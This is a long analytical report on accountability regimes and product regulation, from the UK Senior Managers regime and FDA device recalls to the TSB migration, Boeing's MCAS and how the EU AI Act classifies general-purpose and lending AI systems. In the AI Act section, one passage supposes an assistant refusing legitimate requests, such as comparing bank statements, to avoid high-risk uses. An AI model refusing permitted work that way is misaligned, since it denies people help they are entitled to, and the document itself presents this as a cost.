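Firms themselves must certify every year that staff in certain influential jobs below senior manager level are fit for their roles. In October 2026 the regulators proposed abolishing this requirement, which applies to about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets, estimates that the changes could save firms £229.9 million a year.

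The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the plans as support for economic growth. Recamara's *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (2026) reports that the insurance industry wants the changes sooner. For some senior posts, firms would only have to tell the FCA whom they had appointed, and Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* quotes lawyers who worry about who might be appointed. Advance approval is the regime's main check on competence, so without it the regulators would have to rely more on penalties after something goes wrong.

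### Five conditions for naming a person

Naming a responsible person does little good unless that person is competent to judge the work and gets the information in time. They need the power to stop the work if they spot a problem, and enough independence from their employer to use that power when it will cost the company money. They should also face personal consequences for careless decisions, or their signature may become a formality. None of the four regimes fully meets all five conditions.

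| Condition | Licensed engineer (Texas) | Qualified Person | Data protection officer | Senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Degree, examinations and experience | Degree and experience | Expert knowledge, but no set qualification | Approval by the regulator |
| Information | Must have done or supervised the work | Must know how each batch was made and checked | Right to early involvement and access | Depends heavily on reports from subordinates |
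| Power to stop | Yes, if the work needs a seal | Yes, for every batch | No | Yes, within the manager's area |
| Independence | Weak for employees | Weak, with no EU protection from dismissal | Strong | Very weak, because the manager runs the business |
| Personal consequence | Loss of licence and a fine | Suspension, and penalties under national law | None for the organisation's breaches | Fine, ban or, rarely, prison |

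A senior manager's biggest problem is getting information. Texas engineers may seal only work they did or supervised, so they should know their drawings well, but the head of a bank's trading business answers for thousands of transactions a day and sees almost none of them. The reasonable steps test allows for this because it depends on whether the manager made a proper effort to find out what was going on.

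Data protection officers often have the relevant information but lack the power to stop a company that is determined to ignore their warnings. Unlicensed engineers in industry can also warn their employer, but it can go ahead without their signature, and they don't have the officers' protection from dismissal.

It is difficult to make the same person both independent and liable to a serious personal penalty. It would be unfair to fine data protection officers for decisions that management took against their advice. Senior managers make the decisions, so it is fair to punish them, but they can't be independent of a business they run, and their bonuses may depend on its profits. An organisation can avoid this problem by appointing one person to make decisions and another to monitor them, as banks with both senior managers and data protection officers already do.

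The Qualified Person comes closest to meeting all five conditions in one job, because the job is narrow. Regulators have already decided that the medicine is safe and effective enough to sell and have approved a specification for it, so the Qualified Person only has to decide whether each batch matches that specification. Engineers similarly rely on building codes and published figures for the strength of steel. Without an agreed standard, the person signing would have to decide what counts as safe as well as whether the product is safe, and no examination or licence could guarantee the competence to do that.

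## How well has each approach worked?

### Recalls of medical devices

The best records on product regulation concern American medical devices, because the FDA publishes how each device reached the market and whether it was later recalled. The FDA normally requires a clinical trial before it approves a Class III device. Most Class II devices need only 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. To get it, makers often use laboratory tests alone to show that their device is equivalent to an existing one.

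For years most researchers regarded clearance as the weak point of US medical device regulation. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review, describes a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of the 113 most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009. In 80 of them (71%), the device had reached the market through FDA clearance. But the study covered only recalled devices. If nearly all devices reach the market through clearance, most recalls will involve cleared devices even if clearance works well.

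In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) tracked every device that reached the market through clearance or premarket approval from 2008 to 2017, following them until the end of 2019. They expected cleared devices to have a higher risk of recall, but found that the risk was lower.

| | Cleared (510(k)) | Approved before sale |
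|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Recalled for the most serious reasons | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 13% | 32% |

Approved devices were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given point in their time on the market, and 7.3 times as likely to have one of the most serious recalls.

This doesn't mean that clinical trials make devices worse. The FDA requires approval for a replacement heart valve because a faulty one can kill, whereas a faulty powered wheelchair usually won't. Approved devices also get more scrutiny after sale, so their faults are more likely to be found. Because the regulator applies the strictest rules to the most dangerous products, comparing results mixes up the effect of the rules with the danger that prompted them, which researchers call a selection problem. Separating the two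 would require assigning similar devices to the two routes at random, and no regulator is likely to agree to that.

The figures cast doubt on one assumption behind product regulation, that the product stays the same after testing. A maker can alter an approved medical device through a "supplement", often with little or no new clinical evidence. Earlier researchers found medians ranging from 6.5 to 50 supplements per device, and Dubin and colleagues warn that these changes can add up to an essentially different device. The FDA still records any recall against the original approval.

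Recalls are also an awkward measure of success. Some are for trivial faults, and a regulator that looked harder would find more of them.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The same databases cover devices that use AI, nearly all of which the FDA has cleared. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 of them against recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 devices (6.3%), some many times, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for cleared devices in general.

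Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect investor pressure to launch quickly. A simpler explanation is that big companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

The most recent results come from *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by their makers by August 2024. The raw recall rate was again lower for tested devices, at 2.6% of those with a clinical performance study against 7.8% of those without one. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices, those with no information about a study had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of tested ones, but the plausible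 range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true difference could be nil.

Ren and colleagues also found that makers recalled 12 of the 31 devices (39%) with reports of a usage problem, compared with 3.6% of all other devices. Usage problems include hospitals using the software in ways its maker had not expected. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems arise when a hospital's patients or equipment differ from those in the original tests. If so, this casts doubt on two more assumptions of product regulation, that a product's use is stable and that its misuse is foreseeable. The evidence is thin, though, because the adjusted estimate is again very uncertain and the same fault may cause both the usage report and the recall.

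It is also unclear how many of these recalls had anything to do with AI. Makers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, such as a scanner, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. AI devices had a lower recall rate than the 11.4% that *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) gives for ordinary cleared devices, but this may not mean they are safer. Many had been on sale for only a year or two, and Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so they may have missed problems that makers fixed with an update.

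A clean record also does not mean that a device helps anyone. A 2026 article on this gap is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

### Industrial silicone in breast implants

Recall statistics cover only reported faults, and an outside assessor can miss a fault for years, as happened with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP needed a notified body to assess its quality system before it could use the CE mark. It hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified it in 1997. PIP later began filling most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that it mixed itself, and TÜV Rheinland missed this for about a decade. Around 300,000 women in dozens of countries received PIP implants.

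The details came out in a lawsuit by Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, against TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008 its auditors made eight visits to the factory, all announced, and never looked at the company's business records or tested an implant. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law then in force to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, although they had to act if they had evidence that something was wrong.

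French inspectors visited PIP in March 2010 after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. They found the unapproved gel and stopped sales. A British expert group later estimated that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no sign that the gel was toxic. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

Most of the assumptions of product regulation held in the PIP case. Everyone knew what the implants were for and who made them, and ruptures were a familiar danger. But product regulation assumes that the product on sale matches the one the assessor approved, and PIP deliberately sold a different one. TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's paperwork and procedures, and PIP was paying it, much as steamboat captains had paid their inspectors in the 1840s. So product regulation also depends on an assessor who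 has reason to distrust the maker. The EU responded in 2017 with a medical devices law that requires notified bodies to visit unannounced at least once every five years and test samples.

We can't infer from one fraud how many other certified products differ from their files. Notified bodies so rarely tested products off the shelf that nobody had the data to work it out.

### Does licensing improve the work?

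Economists have studied licensing far more than any other way of holding named people responsible, and most have been unimpressed. In a 2015 White House review, only two of twelve studies found that stricter licensing improved the quality of services, and prices usually rose.

The economists Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle studied the dental records of 464 new US Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with strict or lenient rules for licensing dentists. Air Force dentists had examined all of them. Recruits from the strict states had no better teeth, though dental care cost more there. Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan had a similar finding for American teachers. States that made new teachers pass a test ended up paying higher salaries, with no sign of better teachers.

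Midwife licensing is the main exception. American states and cities began requiring midwives to have licences at different times in the early twentieth century, so D. Mark Anderson and colleagues could compare places that had just introduced the requirement with places that had not yet. They found that licensing cut deaths among mothers by about 7%.

These results are consistent if licensing matters most where many practitioners are dangerously untrained. A law that stops someone with no training from delivering babies may save lives. By the time of the dentistry study, every American dentist had been to dental school, so a stricter exam could do little more than keep some competent people out.

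Even so, the dental and teaching studies are weak evidence about licensing engineers. They measured ordinary quality across thousands of patients or classrooms, while engineers are licensed mainly to prevent rare disasters such as bridge collapses. Of the five conditions for naming a responsible person, a licence addresses only competence, though it also carries some threat of punishment. The economists did not study whether licence holders had the information or the independence to refuse bad work.

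### What data protection officers report

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, looked at several of the other conditions in 2023. Twenty-five regulators questioned organisations and their data protection officers and received more than 17,000 replies. The board published the results in January 2024 as *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*.

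The European Data Protection Board found the results of a survey of data protection officers encouraging. Most officers said that they had the skills they needed, received training, had clear tasks and could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). Regulators also found that some organisations had not appointed an officer when the law required one. Some officers had too little time or money to do the job, held another post that created a conflict of interest, or had no regular way to report to top management.

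An officer with a conflict of interest isn't independent, and one with no budget or no access to the board may learn about a risky project only after it has started. The results probably overstate how well the role works, since an officer who tells a regulator that they aren't independent is reporting their own employer. National regulators also chose their own samples and methods, so the replies aren't representative of Europe. The regulators did not measure whether organisations with strong officers had fewer leaks or unlawful projects.

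### The Senior Managers Regime after ten years

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) assessed its own regime in *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and about 120 answered. Of the senior managers who replied, 94% thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. The PRA admitted that a regulator should be careful with answers from firms it regulates. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the PRA surveyed less than a tenth of the firms it oversees.

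Bank staff were less positive in annual surveys by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. However, there is no group of similar banks outside the regime to compare this with.

Punishment has been rare. Between January 2016 and late 2020 the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and most of the cases it had finished by then concerned older rules. Firms must tell the PRA when they discipline a senior manager for breaking its conduct rules. They reported 16 cases in four and a half years, under a regime covering about 7,850 senior posts. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate for one of these posts, but firms withdrew 98 applications in a single year, and some of those candidates presumably expected to be rejected.

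The FCA's record is similar. It had opened 34 investigations by September 2020 and closed 11 without action, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. Only one had led to a fine, for Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. The FCA has since become slightly more active. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* reports that it opened cases against seven senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025. The investigations it closed in those months had lasted more than five years on average.

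Few penalties could mean that managers are behaving well or that they have little to fear. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) concludes that the lack of enforcement matters little except for the signal it sends. People interviewed for a study described on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) mostly talked about changes in daily habits. Some had seen more professional conduct and clearer records of who decided what. Others complained that managers now called in lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves. Both groups may be describing the same behaviour, since a manager who expects to be questioned later will want everything in writing. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, judges the regime sound in principle but lacking in practice.

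UK ministers reviewed the regime in 2025 and published their conclusions in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). They want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability at the top. The weakest part was the yearly certificate for less senior staff, which several respondents described as a formality. Most of the 58 responses came from the industry that bears the cost, but the complaint is plausible because a firm certifying thousands of employees every year can't examine each one closely.

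### The TSB migration

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca gives the fullest account of what the regime requires in practice. Abarca had been chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers.

TSB had split from Lloyds in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for it in 2015, planning to move TSB onto a version of its own platform by the end of 2017. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and then run the new platform. Abarca, who had been chief executive of the Spanish arm of SABIS, joined TSB in October 2015 to lead the technical side of the move. His statement of responsibilities covered TSB's technology and the migration, and he was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS.

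SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, 11 of which supplied critical or important services. TSB had no contract with any of them for this work.

The project ran late, and in September 2017 TSB postponed the move. The PRA gives Abarca much of the credit for that decision. The next month, a risk report warned the board that the bank still could not understand its exposure to SABIS and the firms behind it. TSB had already moved a few services early, including mobile banking and cash machines, and these kept breaking down, sometimes because the tests had missed a defect. Nobody at TSB formally reconsidered whether SABIS could do the job. In February 2018 SABIS was still working out how to manage its own suppliers.

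On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the move, SABIS asked its four most critical subcontractors to confirm in writing that they were ready. Three replied within a day. On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that a few tests remained but that it felt "comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The fourth subcontractor replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give Lloyds notice and lose its fallback. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

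SABIS finished the remaining tests on 17 April. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter, and that same day he signed a statement for the board. Its one paragraph about SABIS ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The directors received a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but not the letter, and went ahead with the move.

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but the new platform did not work properly. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, along with branch technology, and some card payments went wrong. TSB had no practical means of returning to the Lloyds system. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The bank paid £32.7 million in compensation, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head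 for IT failings*, and in 2022 its two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

In April 2023 the PRA also fined Abarca £81,620. The fine was 15% of his income of about £777,000, less 30% because he agreed to settle. The PRA did not accuse him of dishonesty or recklessness.

The PRA found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to supervise SABIS, which had built the software with its subcontractors. It did not blame him for the faults in the software. He should have made sure that TSB reassessed SABIS when the early services failed. He should also have found out whether the tests were complete and whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' assurances before passing them on. Having the right clauses in the contracts was no defence. The PRA holds that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", even to a company in the same group.

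Abarca's duty was to know which of the statements he received described finished work and which were predictions, and to tell the board. An experienced manager could have met this fairly modest demand with a few more letters and some awkward phone calls. A named person therefore doesn't have to understand or control everything a supplier builds.

Abarca had the competence, and enough power to help postpone the migration once. He lacked information, mostly because he did not press for it. His independence is doubtful too, since the supplier was a sister company he used to run and the bank's owner wanted the migration. The personal penalty came five years after the event and cost him about a tenth of one year's income. It may have made other chief information officers more careful, but it did not help the customers who couldn't get at their money. Better questions might not have uncovered the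 faults in time, but they would probably have led to another delay.

### Boeing's authorised engineers

Aircraft regulation combines both approaches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, but it leaves some of the checking to the manufacturer's own engineers. The FAA used to choose these engineers individually, and they reported directly to the agency. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

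Boeing's engineers assessed several systems on the 737 MAX, including MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made it about four times as strong and extended it to low-speed flight, but the safety assessment the FAA received still described the weaker version. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on two flights, and the pilots lost control.

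In September 2020 the US House transport committee reported on what had gone wrong with the MAX. Its investigators found an internal Boeing survey from 2016, while the MAX was being certified. Of the authorised engineers who took part, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences if they reported it. The committee also found that in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised engineers knew about this, but none told the FAA.

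The survey covers only one company, and an engineer who felt pressure may still have made the right decision. But the engineers were highly competent and many had the information. They lacked independence, because their pay and promotion depended on managers who wanted the aircraft certified on time. Their warnings never reached the FAA official who might have used them. One of the assumptions of product regulation also failed, because the FAA was assessing a version of MCAS that no longer existed.

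Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA now approves the engineers individually again, and managers who interfere with their work can face a personal fine. In 2024 a panel of experts appointed by the FAA found that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but had not eliminated them.

### Why nobody can say which approach works better

None of these researchers compared product regulation with naming a responsible person for the same hazard, and no published study seems to have done so. The selection problem in the device recalls is worse when comparing these two approaches. Lawmakers tend to regulate products when a test can measure the danger in advance, as with pressure vessels, and to license people when each case is different, as in surgery. If one approach has a better record, that may be only because lawmakers used it for easier hazards.

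The results also use measures that can't be converted into each other. A recall means that someone caught a fault after sale, a fine means that a regulator could prove a manager careless, and the officers' survey records opinions. The ideal measure would be the number of people harmed under each approach. Of the research described so far, only the work on steamboats and midwives comes close, and the steamboat figures can't separate the effect of the boiler tests from that of the licences.

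American engineering might offer a better test, because states exempted manufacturers from licensing in different years and to different degrees. A researcher could check whether products became more dangerous when a state no longer required a licensed engineer to approve them. But a lawnmower designed in Texas may injure someone in Ohio, so each state's injury records would mostly reflect other states' laws. The researcher would need to trace thousands of accidents to the state where each product was designed, which injury databases generally don't record.

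## How does the EU AI Act sort general-purpose AI into risk tiers?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and based its method on existing EU product law. Providers would state what their AI system was for, work out its risk tier, check it against a list of requirements and attach the CE mark, much as the maker of a pressure cooker does. The proposal covered unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing.

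This method classifies a system by its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have a specific one. Under the 2021 text, a developer could have released a powerful language model without any high-risk duties, as long as the developer never named a high-risk use for it. A small firm that turned the model into a tool for sorting job applications would have had all those duties, although it knew little about how the developer had trained the model.

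### A separate chapter for models

National governments and the European Parliament proposed different ways to regulate general-purpose AI. In December 2022 the governments agreed on a version of the Act that extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Providers could avoid these requirements by excluding, in good faith, all high-risk uses in their instructions. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed putting duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", its name for large models trained on broad data. That November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models and suggested codes of conduct instead.

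Negotiators settled in December 2023 on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with light duties for most developers and heavier ones for those with the most capable models. The final Act, which the EU published in July 2024, therefore sorts AI systems by their use and models by their capability. A company can be subject to both sets of rules. OpenAI, for example, provides a model and also sells ChatGPT, a system built on it, while the vendor of the lending agent provides only a system.

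### Systems sorted by use

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways for an AI system to be classed as high-risk. The first concerns goods covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk in this way if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to check the product. Software that helps guide a surgical robot is an example.

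The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. A use that isn't on the list doesn't qualify, however risky, until the Commission adds it. Classification also depends on context. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the example of a system that grades students' progress, which is high-risk in a university but not in a language-learning app that leads to no qualification.

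Some systems on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk tier. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), another law firm's guide, the provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing human judgement;
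- it prepares material for an assessment that a human will make.

The system must also not materially influence the decision in a way that could harm someone. A provider that relies on this exemption has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning they use personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's finances or health.

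The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and monitor the system after sale. For nearly all Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and notified bodies have a role only in biometrics.

### Models sorted by capability

Articles 51 to 55 divide general-purpose models into two tiers. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security, and the harm could spread through the many products built on them.

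The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need just under twelve days to do that many. For a language model, a common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion word fragments would need about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded it.

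Computing power is a rough guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the upper tier, using criteria such as the number of parameters, test results and the number of users.

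All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk, the upper tier, must also test for dangerous capabilities, including by trying to make the model misbehave, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack.

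None of these duties depends on a particular use, so a developer can meet all of them without testing whether its model treats loan applicants fairly. The provider of the lending system is responsible for that testing.

### How a customer can become the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or any other firm can take over the provider's duties without having built the system. This happens when the firm:

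- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A firm that converts pressure cookers into sterilisers becomes their manufacturer, and the EU AI Act applies much the same rule to organisations that change the purpose of an AI system. Converting a cooker takes tools and a new valve, but changing the purpose of an AI assistant may take only a new instruction. If a personnel department starts using a general assistant to rank job applicants, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment for software whose inner workings it has never seen.

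A firm in this position needs information from companies further up the supply chain. Since August 2025, the developer of a model has had to tell firms that build on it what tasks it is meant for, what uses are allowed, how to integrate it, and what kinds of data it was trained on. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened two further duties, which will apply when the high-risk rules do.

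When a customer becomes the provider of someone else's system, the original provider must cooperate. The 2026 law specifies that cooperation includes, where relevant, sharing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing. The original provider does not have to cooperate if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

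When a firm builds its own high-risk system from parts supplied by others, it must have a written agreement with each supplier on the information, access and help the supplier will provide. The 2026 law explicitly includes AI models among these parts. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Authorities will be able to fine firms for breaching either duty, and the maximum fine for large companies is the same as for providers of general-purpose models.

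Providers of high-risk systems must use data that meets quality criteria, including for bias, but a vendor that builds such a system on a general-purpose model didn't choose that model's training data and can't inspect it. The vendor can test how its finished product treats different groups of applicants, but it is unclear whether that will satisfy regulators.

### The draft guidelines of May 2026

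Article 25 treats a general-purpose system as having an original purpose that a customer can change. The Act gives no method for determining the purpose of a product whose maker advertises it for everything. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, but released a draft on 19 May.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system is then high-risk, especially if the uses are feasible and foreseeable. This rule could decide how the law treats every general assistant, but it takes up only one paragraph. That paragraph is in the draft's six pages on general principles, compared with 148 pages on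 Annex III, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software.

The Commission would look at everything the provider publishes, including instructions, contracts, usage policies and advertising. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material promotes them. For example, a company can't forbid using its system for recruitment in the small print and then show a recruiter using it to shortlist candidates in its advertisements.

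The guidelines won't bind anyone even when they are final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But they show regulators how the Commission reads the law. Secure Privacy reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of 2026. It had not published one by early December.

### Every assistant or none?

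Developers have argued that the Commission's reading would make nearly every general-purpose product high-risk, because an assistant can attempt almost anything on the Annex III list. *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, a blog post by the standards expert Smith (2026), takes a similar view of the paragraph. DLA Piper describes the Commission's reading as a presumption that "may set a high bar" for providers, since many of them advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public services.

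If the developers are right, the testing burden would be enormous. A credit-scoring firm has to test one system for one job, but the provider of a general assistant might have to show that the assistant can safely score borrowers, mark university exams and assess asylum applications, each of which affects different people and can go wrong in different ways. Product regulation has no procedure for testing a system for every possible use.

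The most detailed defence comes from abeldantas, a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. abeldantas argues that the developers misread the paragraph, because a system becomes high-risk when it is sold for everything without a genuine limit, not merely because it can do a high-risk task. A provider can either meet the high-risk requirements, for the high-risk uses or for the whole system, or exclude those uses. Developers already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so, according to abeldantas, they can't claim to be unable to constrain them.

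The comparison with bombs isn't convincing. Requests for bomb-making instructions are fairly easy to recognise, although models don't always refuse them. But a request to compare two people's bank statements might come from a lender or from a couple deciding which of them should apply for a mortgage. An assistant that refused both would be much less useful, and one that tried to tell them apart would often be wrong.

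The draft doesn't clearly require a technical block. The Commission asks providers to describe their limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials. A developer could therefore rewrite its website and contracts, drop the recruiter from the advertisement, and sell the same assistant outside the high-risk tier. Wilson Sonsini notes that, under the draft, foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. If every developer did this, no assistant would be high-risk, but some customers would still use them to rank job applicants.

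Those customers would probably become providers under Article 25, and the developers, having clearly prohibited this use, would owe them no help. Secure Privacy warns customers about this outcome. But if a developer advertises its assistant for everything, the developer is the provider of a high-risk system from the start and the customer is only a deployer. The wording of the sales material would therefore determine which company has to do the conformity assessment.

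The Commission's reading also fits badly with Article 25, which expressly covers general-purpose systems that were not high-risk until a customer changed their purpose. If all general-purpose systems were already high-risk, that rule would apply to almost nothing. A court might therefore read the draft's paragraph narrowly. The paragraph works best against companies that promote a high-risk use while disclaiming it, where it closes a loophole. For an assistant whose maker promotes no particular use, it mostly affects the paperwork.

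In the same 2026 law, the EU used a different test for "nudification", the creation of realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, and also systems that can readily do it and lack reasonable safeguards, whatever their stated purpose. A provider of a general image generator must therefore take technical precautions and correct known misuse. The test is practical because the forbidden output is easy to describe. It would be harder to apply to credit decisions, where the output may look like an ordinary summary.

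### When the rules take effect

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the 2026 law postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. The European standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

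| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for developers of those models, and most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on nudification and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
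| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

The delay covers Article 25 and the duties of both providers and deployers. Clancy (2026) points out in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that it does not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

Providers also have a reason to launch early. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption suits machines that don't change after they leave the factory, but for software that changes every few weeks, how long it lasts will depend largely on which updates regulators consider significant.

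### Classifying the lending agent

The bank's lending agent is an easier case than a general assistant, because the vendor says what it is for. The classification goes like this:

1. The agent is an AI system, because it infers a recommendation from the documents it receives. A program that applied a few fixed rules written by the bank's staff probably wouldn't be one.
2. It does not fall under any of the nine prohibited practices. The closest is social scoring, which could become relevant if the agent marked applicants down for behaviour that had nothing to do with repaying a loan.
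3. Annex I does not apply, because the agent is neither one of the listed products nor a safety component of one.
4. Annex III does apply. It includes systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings as opposed to companies, and the vendor markets the agent for consumer loans.
5. The exception for fraud detection doesn't help the vendor. DLA Piper reports that the Commission reads it narrowly, so that fraud detection must be the system's main purpose. The second agent, which checks the payslips, might qualify by itself, but its verdict influences the recommendation, and the Commission would assess the two agents together.
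6. The vendor can't use the exemption for minor tasks, because the agent uses personal data to judge each applicant's finances. That is profiling.

The agent is therefore high-risk. The loan officer who makes the final decision doesn't change this because, in the European Commission's view, human involvement doesn't affect a system's purpose.

Small changes to the facts at step 4 would change the answer. An agent that assessed only companies would fall outside the category, even if it looked at an owner who was guaranteeing the company's loan. The Commission's draft is confusing about sole traders, because it counts them as natural persons but says that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business on business data alone does not evaluate a natural person. According to DLA Piper, mortgages and ordinary loans count, but special loans for things like leisure do not. An agent that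 handled only holiday loans might therefore escape the high-risk tier, though being unable to repay a holiday loan harms a borrower in much the same way as being unable to repay any other loan.

The vendor is the agent's provider because it developed the agent and sells it under its own name, even though another company trained the model. The vendor must carry out the conformity assessment, sign a declaration and register the agent. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it would become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its own training used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, which hardly any vendor would do. The company that trained the model remains the model's provider and must give the vendor information about it.

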